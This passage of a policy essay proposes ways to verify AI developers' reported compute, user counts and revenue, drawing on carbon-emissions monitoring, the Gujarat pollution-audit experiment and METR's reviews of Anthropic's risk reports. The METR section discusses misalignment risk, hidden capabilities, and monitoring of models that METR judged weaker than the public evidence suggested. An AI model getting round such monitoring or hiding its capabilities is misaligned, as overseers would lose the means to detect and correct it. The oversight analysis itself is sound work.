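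Revenue figures also depend on what they include. In mid-August 2026, Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was about to pass $40 billion. On 29 September, Mills's Axios article *Scoop* (2026) put the figure at almost $70 billion, as did other outlets. Nine days later, Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) gave $50 billion. The higher figure counted sales through partners the way Anthropic does, because it came from information shared with investors, who wanted a number comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI had not lost any customers between the two articles.

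Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses. OpenAI, for certain partner sales, would record $80 of revenue. Both are left with $80, and both methods comply with US accounting rules. The method depends on whether the company is an agent for someone else or the principal in the sale, which roughly means that it controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

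The $70 billion figure was a correct answer to a question from investors, but most readers didn't know about the question. The growth rate published with it is more doubtful. Mills's September article reported growth of more than 70% since the beginning of July, which implies a starting point of about $41 billion. That is close to the figure reported in August, when OpenAI was still counting only its own share of those partner sales. If the starting point used this narrower method and the end point used the wider one, most of the growth came from the change of method, because growth under the narrower method, from $41 billion to $50 billion, is only about 22%.

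The adjustment is also much larger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Removing partners' money took 29% off OpenAI's figure, whereas a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that the same change would take 6% to 10% off Anthropic's. OpenAI's partners may sell more of its services, or keep more of each sale. A verifier would have to read the partner contracts to find out.

For a smaller company, the choice between accounting as a principal and as an agent could decide which legal duties apply. If a developer sells $600 million of services through a cloud provider that keeps a fifth, its revenue is $600 million as a principal and $480 million as an agent. Using the term "gross revenue" in a law doesn't settle this by itself, because an agent can argue that its own share is its only revenue, so the law should specify whether money kept by a partner counts.

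### How California's agencies reported zero

A loose definition can also lead to a count of zero. A 2023 California law requires an annual inventory of the "high-risk automated decision systems" that state agencies use. The term covers systems that assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions about education, employment, health care or criminal justice. For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies replied and none reported such a system.

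Yet the corrections department was using COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners to help decide on their rehabilitation. In 2020 the employment department had paused payments to 1.1 million people after using software to score unemployment claims for fraud, and about 600,000 of the claims turned out to be legitimate. When CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, asked whether these systems qualified, the state's chief technology officer replied that it was up to agencies to interpret the law, and that his department relied on what they reported. Two researchers later requested the data behind the zero and received a single spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency, as they describe in CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026).

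The next inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), listed six systems in use, including COMPAS and a fraud-detection system at the employment department. The legal definition was the same, and Johnson reports in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the corrections department had already used COMPAS for at least a decade.

Johnson reports that the technology department attributed the increase to closer evaluation of agencies' answers, including meetings with them. That can be only part of the explanation, because the department says it interviewed agencies that had declared a high-risk system. Such interviews can help it remove systems that don't belong on the list, and six agencies did withdraw entries, but they can't help it find systems that agencies never mentioned. The two researchers name other systems still missing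 from the list, including one that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people.

The second inventory made one improvement that a regulator of AI developers could copy. It listed the seven systems that agencies had withdrawn and gave the reason for each. The transport department, for example, explained that its traffic-analysis tools informed general research and did not affect any individual. An outsider can dispute a reason like that but has no basis for disputing an unexplained "no". A developer that reports no automated agents among its users should likewise have to list the kinds of account it considered and say why it excluded them.

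### What a checkable definition contains

For the example developer's assistant, a definition precise enough to check might read:

> "Weekly active people" means the number of accounts that sent at least one message between 00:00 UTC on Monday and 24:00 UTC on Sunday, according to the message log as it stood five days later. Accounts that share a verified phone number count once. Accounts flagged by version 3 of the automation filter do not count.

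A checkable definition of weekly users fixes the period, down to the time zone, so the developer can't pick its best seven days. It counts accounts that sent a message, not those that only opened the app, and merges duplicates by a rule that two people can apply separately and get the same result. It also names the log and the date on which to read it, because companies continue to delete spam accounts and repair records after the week ends.

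The rule for duplicates will make mistakes, such as counting a couple who share a phone number as one user, or counting someone with two phones twice. A verifier can confirm that the developer followed the rule and can test a sample to estimate how often the rule is wrong. The report should give both findings separately. The developer should also list the 15 million logged-out identifiers, the 25 million app identifiers and the 5 million agents on their own lines, because adding them to the 34 million would produce a total with no clear meaning.

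Methods have to change as products do, so the definition should include a rule for restating old figures. Whenever a developer changes its method or finds an error, it should recalculate earlier periods and publish the old figure, the new figure and the difference together, as Twitter did for five quarters. The first announcement should give the size of the change, which Facebook's did not. If the $70 billion estimate of OpenAI's revenue had come with a July figure calculated in the same way, readers could have seen how much of the growth was real.

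A developer can restate past figures only if it still has the old records, but privacy is a good reason to delete records of what people did online. Keeping only a sample would reduce this conflict. The example developer could keep activity records, without the content of any messages, for a random 1% of its 40 million accounts (about 400,000) and any accounts linked to them. If 5% of the sampled accounts were wrongly counted, the margin of error would be about 0.07 percentage points either way, or about 27,000 accounts across all 40 million. Twitter could have corrected all twelve quarters with a sample like this.

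## Setting the required accuracy: what greenhouse-gas reporting teaches

After deciding what a developer must count, a regulator has to decide how accurate the count must be. Regulators of greenhouse-gas emissions have dealt with this for carbon dioxide (CO2). As with training compute, companies usually calculate their CO2 emissions from other measurements and hold most of the evidence themselves. The EU Emissions Trading System has unusually detailed rules. Power stations, factories and airlines in the system must surrender one allowance for each tonne they emit. Allowances cost money, so every operator has a reason to underreport.

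### How the EU checks a tonne of carbon

Before the reporting year starts, the operator writes a monitoring plan and a national authority approves it. Under the consolidated monitoring regulation (European Union, 2024), the plan explains how the operator will measure each fuel and each source of emissions. It also lists the department responsible for each procedure, the location of the records and the computer system used. The operator must keep its data in a form that lets the verifier and the authority reproduce the emissions figure.

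Operators need new approval to add an emission source or switch to a different kind of measurement. If they aren't sure whether a change is significant enough to need approval, they follow the old and new plans in parallel and keep both sets of results.

An annex to the same regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), sets the required accuracy in steps called tiers. For the quantity of fuel burned, the permitted uncertainty over the year is ±7.5% at tier 1, ±5% at tier 2, ±2.5% at tier 3 and ±1.5% at tier 4. The limits for flaring, the burning off of waste gas, are looser, at ±17.5%, ±12.5% and ±7.5%. Sites that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year must normally use the highest tier for their main fuels. They can drop a tier or two if they show that the better method is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive.

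"Unreasonably expensive" has a formula. Suppose a fuel causes 200,000 tonnes of emissions a year, the operator's meter is accurate to ±5%, and the required tier is ±2.5%. The regulation values the improvement at €80 a tonne:

(5% − 2.5%) × 200,000 × €80 = €400,000 a year.

If a better meter costs less than that, the operator has to buy it.

After the year ends, the operator writes its emissions report and an accredited verifier checks it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) requires reasonable assurance. The verifier traces figures back to the original readings, compares them with outside data, repeats calculations and normally visits the site to look for fuels or chimneys the report omits. For an airline, it uses air-traffic data, such as Eurocontrol's, to look for missing flights. The operator must correct the errors the verifier finds. The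 verifier can then pass the report, declare that it still contains material misstatements, or state that it couldn't reach an opinion because evidence was missing or the operator had departed from its plan.

| Size of site (tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year) | Materiality level | Uncertainty limit for the whole site if the tiers are unworkable |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 | 5% | ±7.5% |
| 50,000 to 500,000 | 5% | ±5% |
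| Over 500,000 | 2% | ±2.5% |

Airlines have a materiality level of 5% up to 500,000 tonnes and 2% above that.

Materiality and permitted uncertainty are separate allowances. The regulation defines a misstatement as an omission, misrepresentation or error, excluding the uncertainty that the tiers already permit. For example, a site that emits a million tonnes has a materiality level of 20,000 tonnes. A meter working within its permitted ±1.5% could be off by 15,000 tonnes without causing a misstatement. Leaving out a boiler that emitted 15,000 tonnes is a misstatement, though too small on its own to fail the report. If the verifier also finds an arithmetical error of 6,000 tonnes in the same direction, the two misstatements total 21,000 tonnes and exceed the materiality level.

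A misstatement below the percentage thresholds still counts as material if it could affect how the authority treats the report. The verifier can consider the misstatement's nature and circumstances.

### The American programmes

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has no outside verifier. A representative of each company certifies its report, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs automated checks and asks about figures that look wrong. These checks are cheap to run and good at catching missing entries, wrong units and sudden jumps, but they are much worse at catching a false figure that is consistent with the rest of the report.

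The State of California's *California Code of Regulations*, by contrast, requires third-party verification of any report showing at least 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. In some years the verifier can do less than a full verification, but it must explain that choice if emissions have changed by more than 25% since the previous report. This kind of trigger would need adjusting for AI, because if frontier training compute doubles every six months, a leading developer's figure will change by far more than 25% every year.

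The federal programme may not last. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 categories of emitter (*Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). Most of the oil and gas industry would stop reporting until reporting year 2034. The agency then moved the deadline for 2025 emissions from March to 30 October 2026, when it expected the repeal to be finished (Chemnick, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, 2026). No final repeal seems to have followed by early December. The programme covers about 8,200 large emitters, and some want to keep it. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that the oil and gas industry is trying to weaken the methane rules while saving the federal system it relies on.

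### Methane: honest reports, poor methods

A company can follow its approved method exactly and still report a figure that is badly wrong. Methane from American oil and gas is the best-known case. The EPA's national inventory relies heavily on multiplying the number of wells, tanks and other equipment by the average emissions for each type. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) instead started from ground measurements at individual facilities and compared the results with aircraft observations over areas that produce about 30% of the country's gas.

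Scaling up to the whole country gave an estimate for 2015 of 13 million tonnes, give or take 2 million, which is about 60% more than the official inventory. Even the low end of that range, 11 million tonnes, is about a third higher than the inventory.

Alvarez and colleagues think the likely reason is that the inventory's methods miss emissions during abnormal operation. Inside Climate News' *Oil and Gas Fields Leak Far More Methane than EPA Reports* describes operator errors and equipment failures, particularly at tank vents, as a big source of emissions. If a hatch sticks open for a week, multiplying the number of tanks by a standard factor won't capture the extra methane, and an auditor who repeats the calculation will get the same low figure.

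*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) combined 15 aircraft surveys of six producing regions and estimated that 2.95% of the gas produced there escaped, roughly three times the rate implied by the national inventory. Rates in individual regions ranged from 0.75% to 9.63%. The estimate isn't directly comparable with the national inventory, because the six regions cover only 29% of American gas production and differ greatly from one another. Aircraft also miss small leaks, which Sherwin and colleagues had to simulate.

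Neither study shows that companies lied. The inventory is the government's own estimate, and a company that used the prescribed factors reported what the rules required.

Sherwin and colleagues also found that, in most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced more than half of the emissions from all well sites. If 1% of sites cause most of the emissions, a verifier who checks 50 sites at random has about a 60% chance of missing all of them. Computing jobs are probably just as uneven, since one training run can use more compute than thousands of experiments. A verifier should therefore check every large job and use random sampling only for the small ones.

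### China: false readings and false laboratory reports

Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, studied a case where misreporting is a more plausible explanation. China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from coal plants in July 2014, and monitors in the plants' chimneys then recorded an average fall of about 14% in the concentration of the gas. Karplus and colleagues compared these readings with satellite measurements of the gas over the plants. The two sources broadly agreed where the new limits were less strict, but in the regions with the strictest limits, the monitors showed large reductions that the satellite data did not confirm.

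The mismatch looks suspicious because it appeared where plants had most to gain from false readings, but it doesn't prove that any particular plant falsified its readings. A satellite measures the gas in a wide column of air, including gas from other sources, and wind and cloud add error. A regulator can still use the comparison to send inspectors to places where the satellite and plant readings disagree.

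There were later cases of forgery in China's carbon market. A coal plant's CO2 emissions depend on how much carbon is in its coal, and plants were supposed to have samples tested. Plants without test results had to use a deliberately high default value, so a laboratory report showing a lower value could save a plant a lot of money. In March 2022 China's environment ministry named four consulting, testing and verification firms. It accused some of falsifying test reports or helping power companies produce false coal samples, and others of verifying so carelessly that the resulting reports were unreliable.

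Methane and the Chinese cases need different remedies. A regulator that suspects poor estimates should pay for better measurements and change the approved method. More accurate instruments won't help much if someone can edit the readings, so a regulator that suspects forgery needs evidence from outside the company. It also needs verifiers who gain nothing from a favorable result, which is difficult when the company being checked chooses and pays them.

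### A monitoring plan for compute

The closest existing rule for compute, in the European Commission's guidelines, allows a 30% margin of error, four times the uncertainty permitted at the least strict tier for fuel. The guidelines also don't require developers to get their method approved beforehand.

The margin is wide partly because developers sometimes have to make the estimate before training has finished. That is a good reason to accept a loose forecast, but not a loose figure filed after training. A regulator could accept ±30% when a developer notifies it of a planned run and require a more accurate figure once the run is over.

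For the example developer, the tiers in the final report might look like this:

| Method | Permitted uncertainty | Compute it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Chips × peak speed × time × utilisation, with utilisation read from counters on the chips throughout the run | ±5% | Pre-training, 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Detailed count of operations for each training phase, from logged tokens and the model's design | ±10% | Reinforcement learning, 2.5 × 10^25; synthetic data, 2.0 × 10^25 |
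| Short formula (6 × parameters × tokens) | ±20% | Abandoned runs, 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Chips × peak speed × time × a default utilisation of 60% | None, because the default is meant to overstate | Any run with missing or unreliable records |

These percentages are illustrative, and a regulator would have to test them on runs whose operations it had counted independently. The ±5% tier may be too ambitious, since the hardware and parameter methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues caution that both methods are approximations.

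Under the European definition, the model's total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. If the permitted errors in its three parts all ran in the same direction, they would add up to

0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75 × 10^25 FLOP,

or about 7%. If they were independent, they would partly cancel out:

√(0.30² + 0.25² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.44 × 10^25 FLOP,

or about 4%. The true figure would then lie between 1.01 × 10^26 and 1.09 × 10^26, just above the American threshold of 10^26. With a 30% margin, it could be anywhere from 7.4 × 10^25 to 1.37 × 10^26. The regulator shouldn't simply assume that the errors are independent, though. A wrong figure for the chips' peak speed, for example, would push every hardware-based line in the same direction.

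The plan would also have to specify which records the developer keeps. Erben and colleagues point out that in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so submitting a log for every chip would be unwieldy. They suggest regulators consider accepting averages for the number of chips, utilisation and running time. The developer could file those averages for each job and keep the detailed logs for a verifier to sample.

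A materiality level of 5% would be a reasonable starting point. The broadest count for the example model is 1.45 × 10^26 FLOP, so 5% is 7.25 × 10^24 FLOP, or about two days of computing on all 100,000 chips. The plan would also need the EU's additional test for errors that change how the authority treats a report, because an omission of less than 5% can still bring a model's reported compute below a legal threshold.

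**Small items.** The EU lets operators make rough estimates for very small fuel uses, as long as the estimates are cautious and are included in the site's total. Together, these uses must usually make up less than 2% of the site's emissions. Erben and colleagues' cut-off for detailed tracking of compute is far looser, at 20%. They chose it by rounding up the gap that typically remains after averaging the two methods of calculation. But measurement error can make a total too high or too low, whereas leaving something out always makes it too low. A 2% limit, with a cautious estimate for whatever falls below it, would be much harder to exploit.

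**Defaults.** The default utilisation of 60% is the top of the range that Erben and colleagues give for training language models. Applied to the example developer's pre-training, it would produce 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6.0 × 10^25, so the developer would have a strong reason to keep proper records. But a high default also gives the developer a reason to forge measurements, as the Chinese cases show, so the verifier should concentrate on any reading that replaces the default. Similarly, under the EU's new charge on the carbon in imported goods, importers who use actual emissions values from 2026 must have them verified.

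### Where the comparison with carbon fails

Carbon accounting relies on the fact that completely burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.66 tonnes of CO2, regardless of who burns it or why. A verifier who knows how much fuel a plant bought, how much it has left and how much carbon the fuel contains can therefore calculate the emissions fairly accurately. The EU's rules require operators to use invoices from independent fuel suppliers instead of their own meters when the invoices are at least as accurate and less open to error or manipulation.

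No such constant connects electricity with training. How much arithmetic a chip does per kilowatt-hour depends on its design, the number format and how well the software keeps it busy. Even a perfect measurement of the arithmetic wouldn't show its purpose, because the example developer's chips could draw similar power whether they were training a model or serving users. An electricity bill can help show that a reported total is impossible, but not how much of the total was training.

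In this respect compute is more like sulphur dioxide than CO2. Coal plants use scrubbers to remove sulphur from their exhaust, so the fuel alone doesn't determine how much they emit, and regulators have to rely on readings from the chimney. Utilisation has a similar role in the compute formula, and a developer could falsify it much as a plant could falsify its chimney readings.

The cost test doesn't carry over to compute either. The EU can value a better meter at €80 a tonne because each tonne emitted requires an allowance with a market price. An extra 10^24 FLOP has no such price, and it matters mainly when it could push a model over a legal threshold. A regulator could therefore require the most accurate method for any model within, say, 30% of a threshold and accept cheaper methods elsewhere.

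Power stations also change slowly, so an operator can often use much the same plan for years. AI developers change their training methods in the middle of a run. If they had to wait for approval each time, they would either lose weeks of work or stop telling the regulator about changes. In doubtful cases, the EU requires the operator to keep records by both the old and the new method, and this would probably have to become the normal procedure for AI.

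## Choosing the verifier and keeping it independent

A monitoring plan is useful only if someone competent compares the developer's figures with it and reports honestly on the result. In most financial audits, the company under audit hires and pays the auditor, and Illinois has adopted the same arrangement in its AI law. An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator has to decide who chooses the verifier and who pays.

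### Four arrangements

Public inspectors have legal powers that no contractor has. They can demand records, arrive without notice and return the following year even if the developer disliked their findings. A single agency would also see confidential figures from several developers, and might notice, for example, that one reports far lower utilisation than its rivals on similar chips. However, such an agency would be difficult to staff. Brundage and colleagues, who propose a system of private AI audits, warn against relying entirely on governments for the necessary expertise, capacity and speed.

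Private auditors paid by the developer could probably start soonest, because they don't require a new agency or fund. They can offer salaries closer to the industry's and keep the same team on one client for years, which helps when the client's systems take months to understand. Secrecy need not rule them out, since companies already give sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (specialists hired to break into a company's systems), as Brundage and colleagues point out.

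A public body could assign the auditor and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to. A developer then couldn't reward a favourable report with more work or punish an unfavourable one by changing auditors. But the body might assign an auditor that lacks the right skills or also works for a competitor.

These arrangements can also be combined, so that private firms do the detailed work while a public body licenses them and repeats some of their checks. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting reforms of 2002. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

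### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these choices comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, dissatisfied with government inspections, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly private audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air emissions and waste water, and sent the readings to the state regulator. On paper, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

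*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

Together with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old rules and randomly selected the other 233 for new ones:

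1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings showed.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were called back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

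Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants kept dust from boiler chimneys within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% of plants above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors seem to have chosen figures that would pass without attracting attention.

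| Outcome, all pollutants | Under the old rules | Effect of the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | Down 23 percentage points, or about 80% |
| Excess of audit readings just below the limit, compared with back-checks | 27 percentage points | Down 19 percentage points, or about 70% |
| Average gap between audits and back-checks | Audits 0.30 standard deviations too low | About 70% of the gap closed |
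| Actual pollution, about six months after the last audits | Baseline for comparison | Down 0.21 standard deviations |
| Readings actually within the limit at that time | 57% | Up 3 percentage points, which could be chance |

(A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.)

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

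The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules also contributed, and the estimated reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings. The dirtiest plants probably responded to honest reporting because the regulator was most likely to penalize them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under half.

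Because the new rules came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but every plant under the new rules got that change at the same time, so the evidence for its separate effect is weaker. The new rules also had no clear effect on missing reports. About three plants in ten submitted no audit in a typical year under either system, some because they said the law didn't apply to them. An AI developer that wrongly places itself below a compute threshold would escape an audit in the same way.

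### Adapting the design to a few AI developers

The conflict of interest also exists outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Random assignment is harder in AI, though. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas there are a handful of frontier developers and few organisations that can audit them, so a developer could often guess which auditor it would get. But most of the benefit may come from having someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor, which a public body can do without a lottery. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. A non-renewable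 three-year term would suit audits of AI developers, because the auditor would have time to learn the systems and no reason to go easy on the developer to win a second contract.

Back-checks would also need redesigning. If an auditor in Gujarat invented ten readings, each with an independent 20% chance of being repeated, there was only about an 11% chance (0.8^10) that none would be repeated. The example developer files one compute total a year, so repeating 20% of reports would mean checking it about once every five years. A second team should instead repeat part of every report. Each year, it could recalculate the compute used in the example developer's main pre-training run (6.0 × 10^25 FLOP) and in a random sample of its smaller jobs.

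Even then, these back-checks would be weaker than Gujarat's, because the engineering colleges there took their own samples from the chimneys, while a second auditor of an AI developer would mostly read the same logs as the first. The second auditor could catch a careless or corrupt first auditor, but not a developer that had altered its logs.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. No comparable estimate exists for AI, where the benefit of an accurate compute figure is much harder to express in dollars. A fund would also need a rule for dividing the cost between large and small developers.

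### AI Assurance Levels

How far an audit can be trusted also depends on what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about particular systems | The best of existing practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
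| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the organisation | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out a successful lie about something important. At AAL-1, an auditor can find contradictions, faulty reasoning and missing evidence in what the company provides, but has little protection against a consistent set of false records. AAL-2 makes deception harder because the auditor can compare more sources within the company, such as staff interviews and chip allocation records. But a clean opinion at AAL-2 doesn't mean the auditor has ruled out material deception.

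The levels therefore measure something different from limited and reasonable assurance. An auditor could recalculate every line of the example developer's compute report and still depend entirely on logs the developer supplied. An opinion should state both how much the auditor tested and where the evidence came from.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. The compute total for a finished training run stays the same unless someone finds an error, but an opinion on how well a developer detects incidents could be out of date as soon as the developer changes its monitoring software. Brundage and colleagues designed their assurance levels for claims about safety and security, so a regulator that wanted assurance on user numbers or revenue would have to add those to the auditor's instructions.

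### What the Illinois audit will reach

From 2028, SB 315 will require an independent auditor with access to the developer's materials to assess each year whether the developer has "substantially" complied with its own safety framework. The public will get a summary of the audit. But the developer will select and pay the auditor, as industrial plants did under Gujarat's old rules for pollution audits.

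The word "substantially" works like a materiality threshold, but without a number. If a framework promises 20 safety tests and the developer runs 19, one auditor might call that substantial compliance. Another might object that the missing test checked whether the model would help with biological weapons. As with small but consequential errors in carbon reporting, the auditor needs a rule for commitments that matter more than others.

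The audit will cover a compute figure only if the framework depends on it. If the example developer promises to repeat its safety tests whenever training compute doubles, the auditor has to know the compute to judge whether the developer kept the promise. If the framework doesn't mention compute, the auditor could give a clean opinion without calculating it. The same applies to user numbers. Revenue matters mainly for deciding which companies the law covers, and a company that wrongly decides it isn't covered won't hire an auditor.

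The audit can partly cover incidents. If the framework describes how staff identify and escalate them, the auditor can test whether staff follow that procedure. This test doesn't provide an opinion that the developer reported every incident. Illinois would have to ask for that opinion explicitly.

California legislators have proposed regulating verifiers. SB 813, introduced in 2025, originally proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certification give developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient body, so the scheme would depend on the attorney general removing lax certifiers. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct by auditors. A register would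 help the state spot bad auditors, but it wouldn't remove auditors' financial reason to please clients. Gujarat's auditors invented readings even though they were certified.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside verifier's conclusions depend on its access. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The argument rested on eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment was unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

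In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but it made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions after Anthropic commented.

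METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A published summary that gave only METR's conclusion would have hidden that they rejected much of Anthropic's argument for it.

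The internal version also contained examples Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good reason to give verifiers unredacted documents, but the reviewers still depended on the examples Anthropic had chosen to write down. They didn't inspect the monitoring system or search its records for other failures.

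METR has had better access on other occasions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. METR acknowledged that its practices would still not withstand a developer trying to game the review. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR published an updated review alongside the original, so readers could see what had changed.

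By November 2026 METR had much deeper access, which it used to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's public report had called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, though a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

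An auditor who only compared the public statement with that indicator would have passed it, because 1.97 is less than two. But the statement left out the uncertainty, and a small error could have put the true figure at two or more. The example developer could leave out the uncertainty in the same way when reporting a compute total of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A verifier should therefore check that a developer publishes the margin of error with any figure close to a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

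This deeper access came with heavier redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which may well be true, but readers can't check it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that redactions had occurred and state whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Those are sensible minimum terms for any confidential audit.

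### Scarce experts, secrets and auditor-shopping

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't send its supervisor away. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that they are too close to Anthropic's staff to count as independent by the standards of accountancy. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

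The point about authority seems right, even if both sides have good intentions. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk-assessment team, and that it could not veto their published risk analysis. These terms are much better than those of the October review. But Anthropic agreed to them voluntarily, and only a law could stop it from withdrawing them after a damaging report.

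The evidence on social ties is more mixed. Some accounting researchers have argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But in Gujarat, the same audit firms reported much more honestly once their pay and next assignment no longer depended on the plant. Better incentives may reduce bias a good deal without replacing the auditors. However, the experiment didn't test friendship, which is a different kind of tie from a fee.

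Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. This would make auditors more independent but worsen the shortage of experts, since many of the people who understand frontier training learned about it at a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that audit firms share specialists through subcontracting and consortia. A regulator could also reserve specialists for the work that requires them. Judging whether a model might be misaligned takes rare expertise, but much of the work of checking compute and user figures is reconciling logs, contracts and invoices, which experienced data and financial auditors already know how to do.

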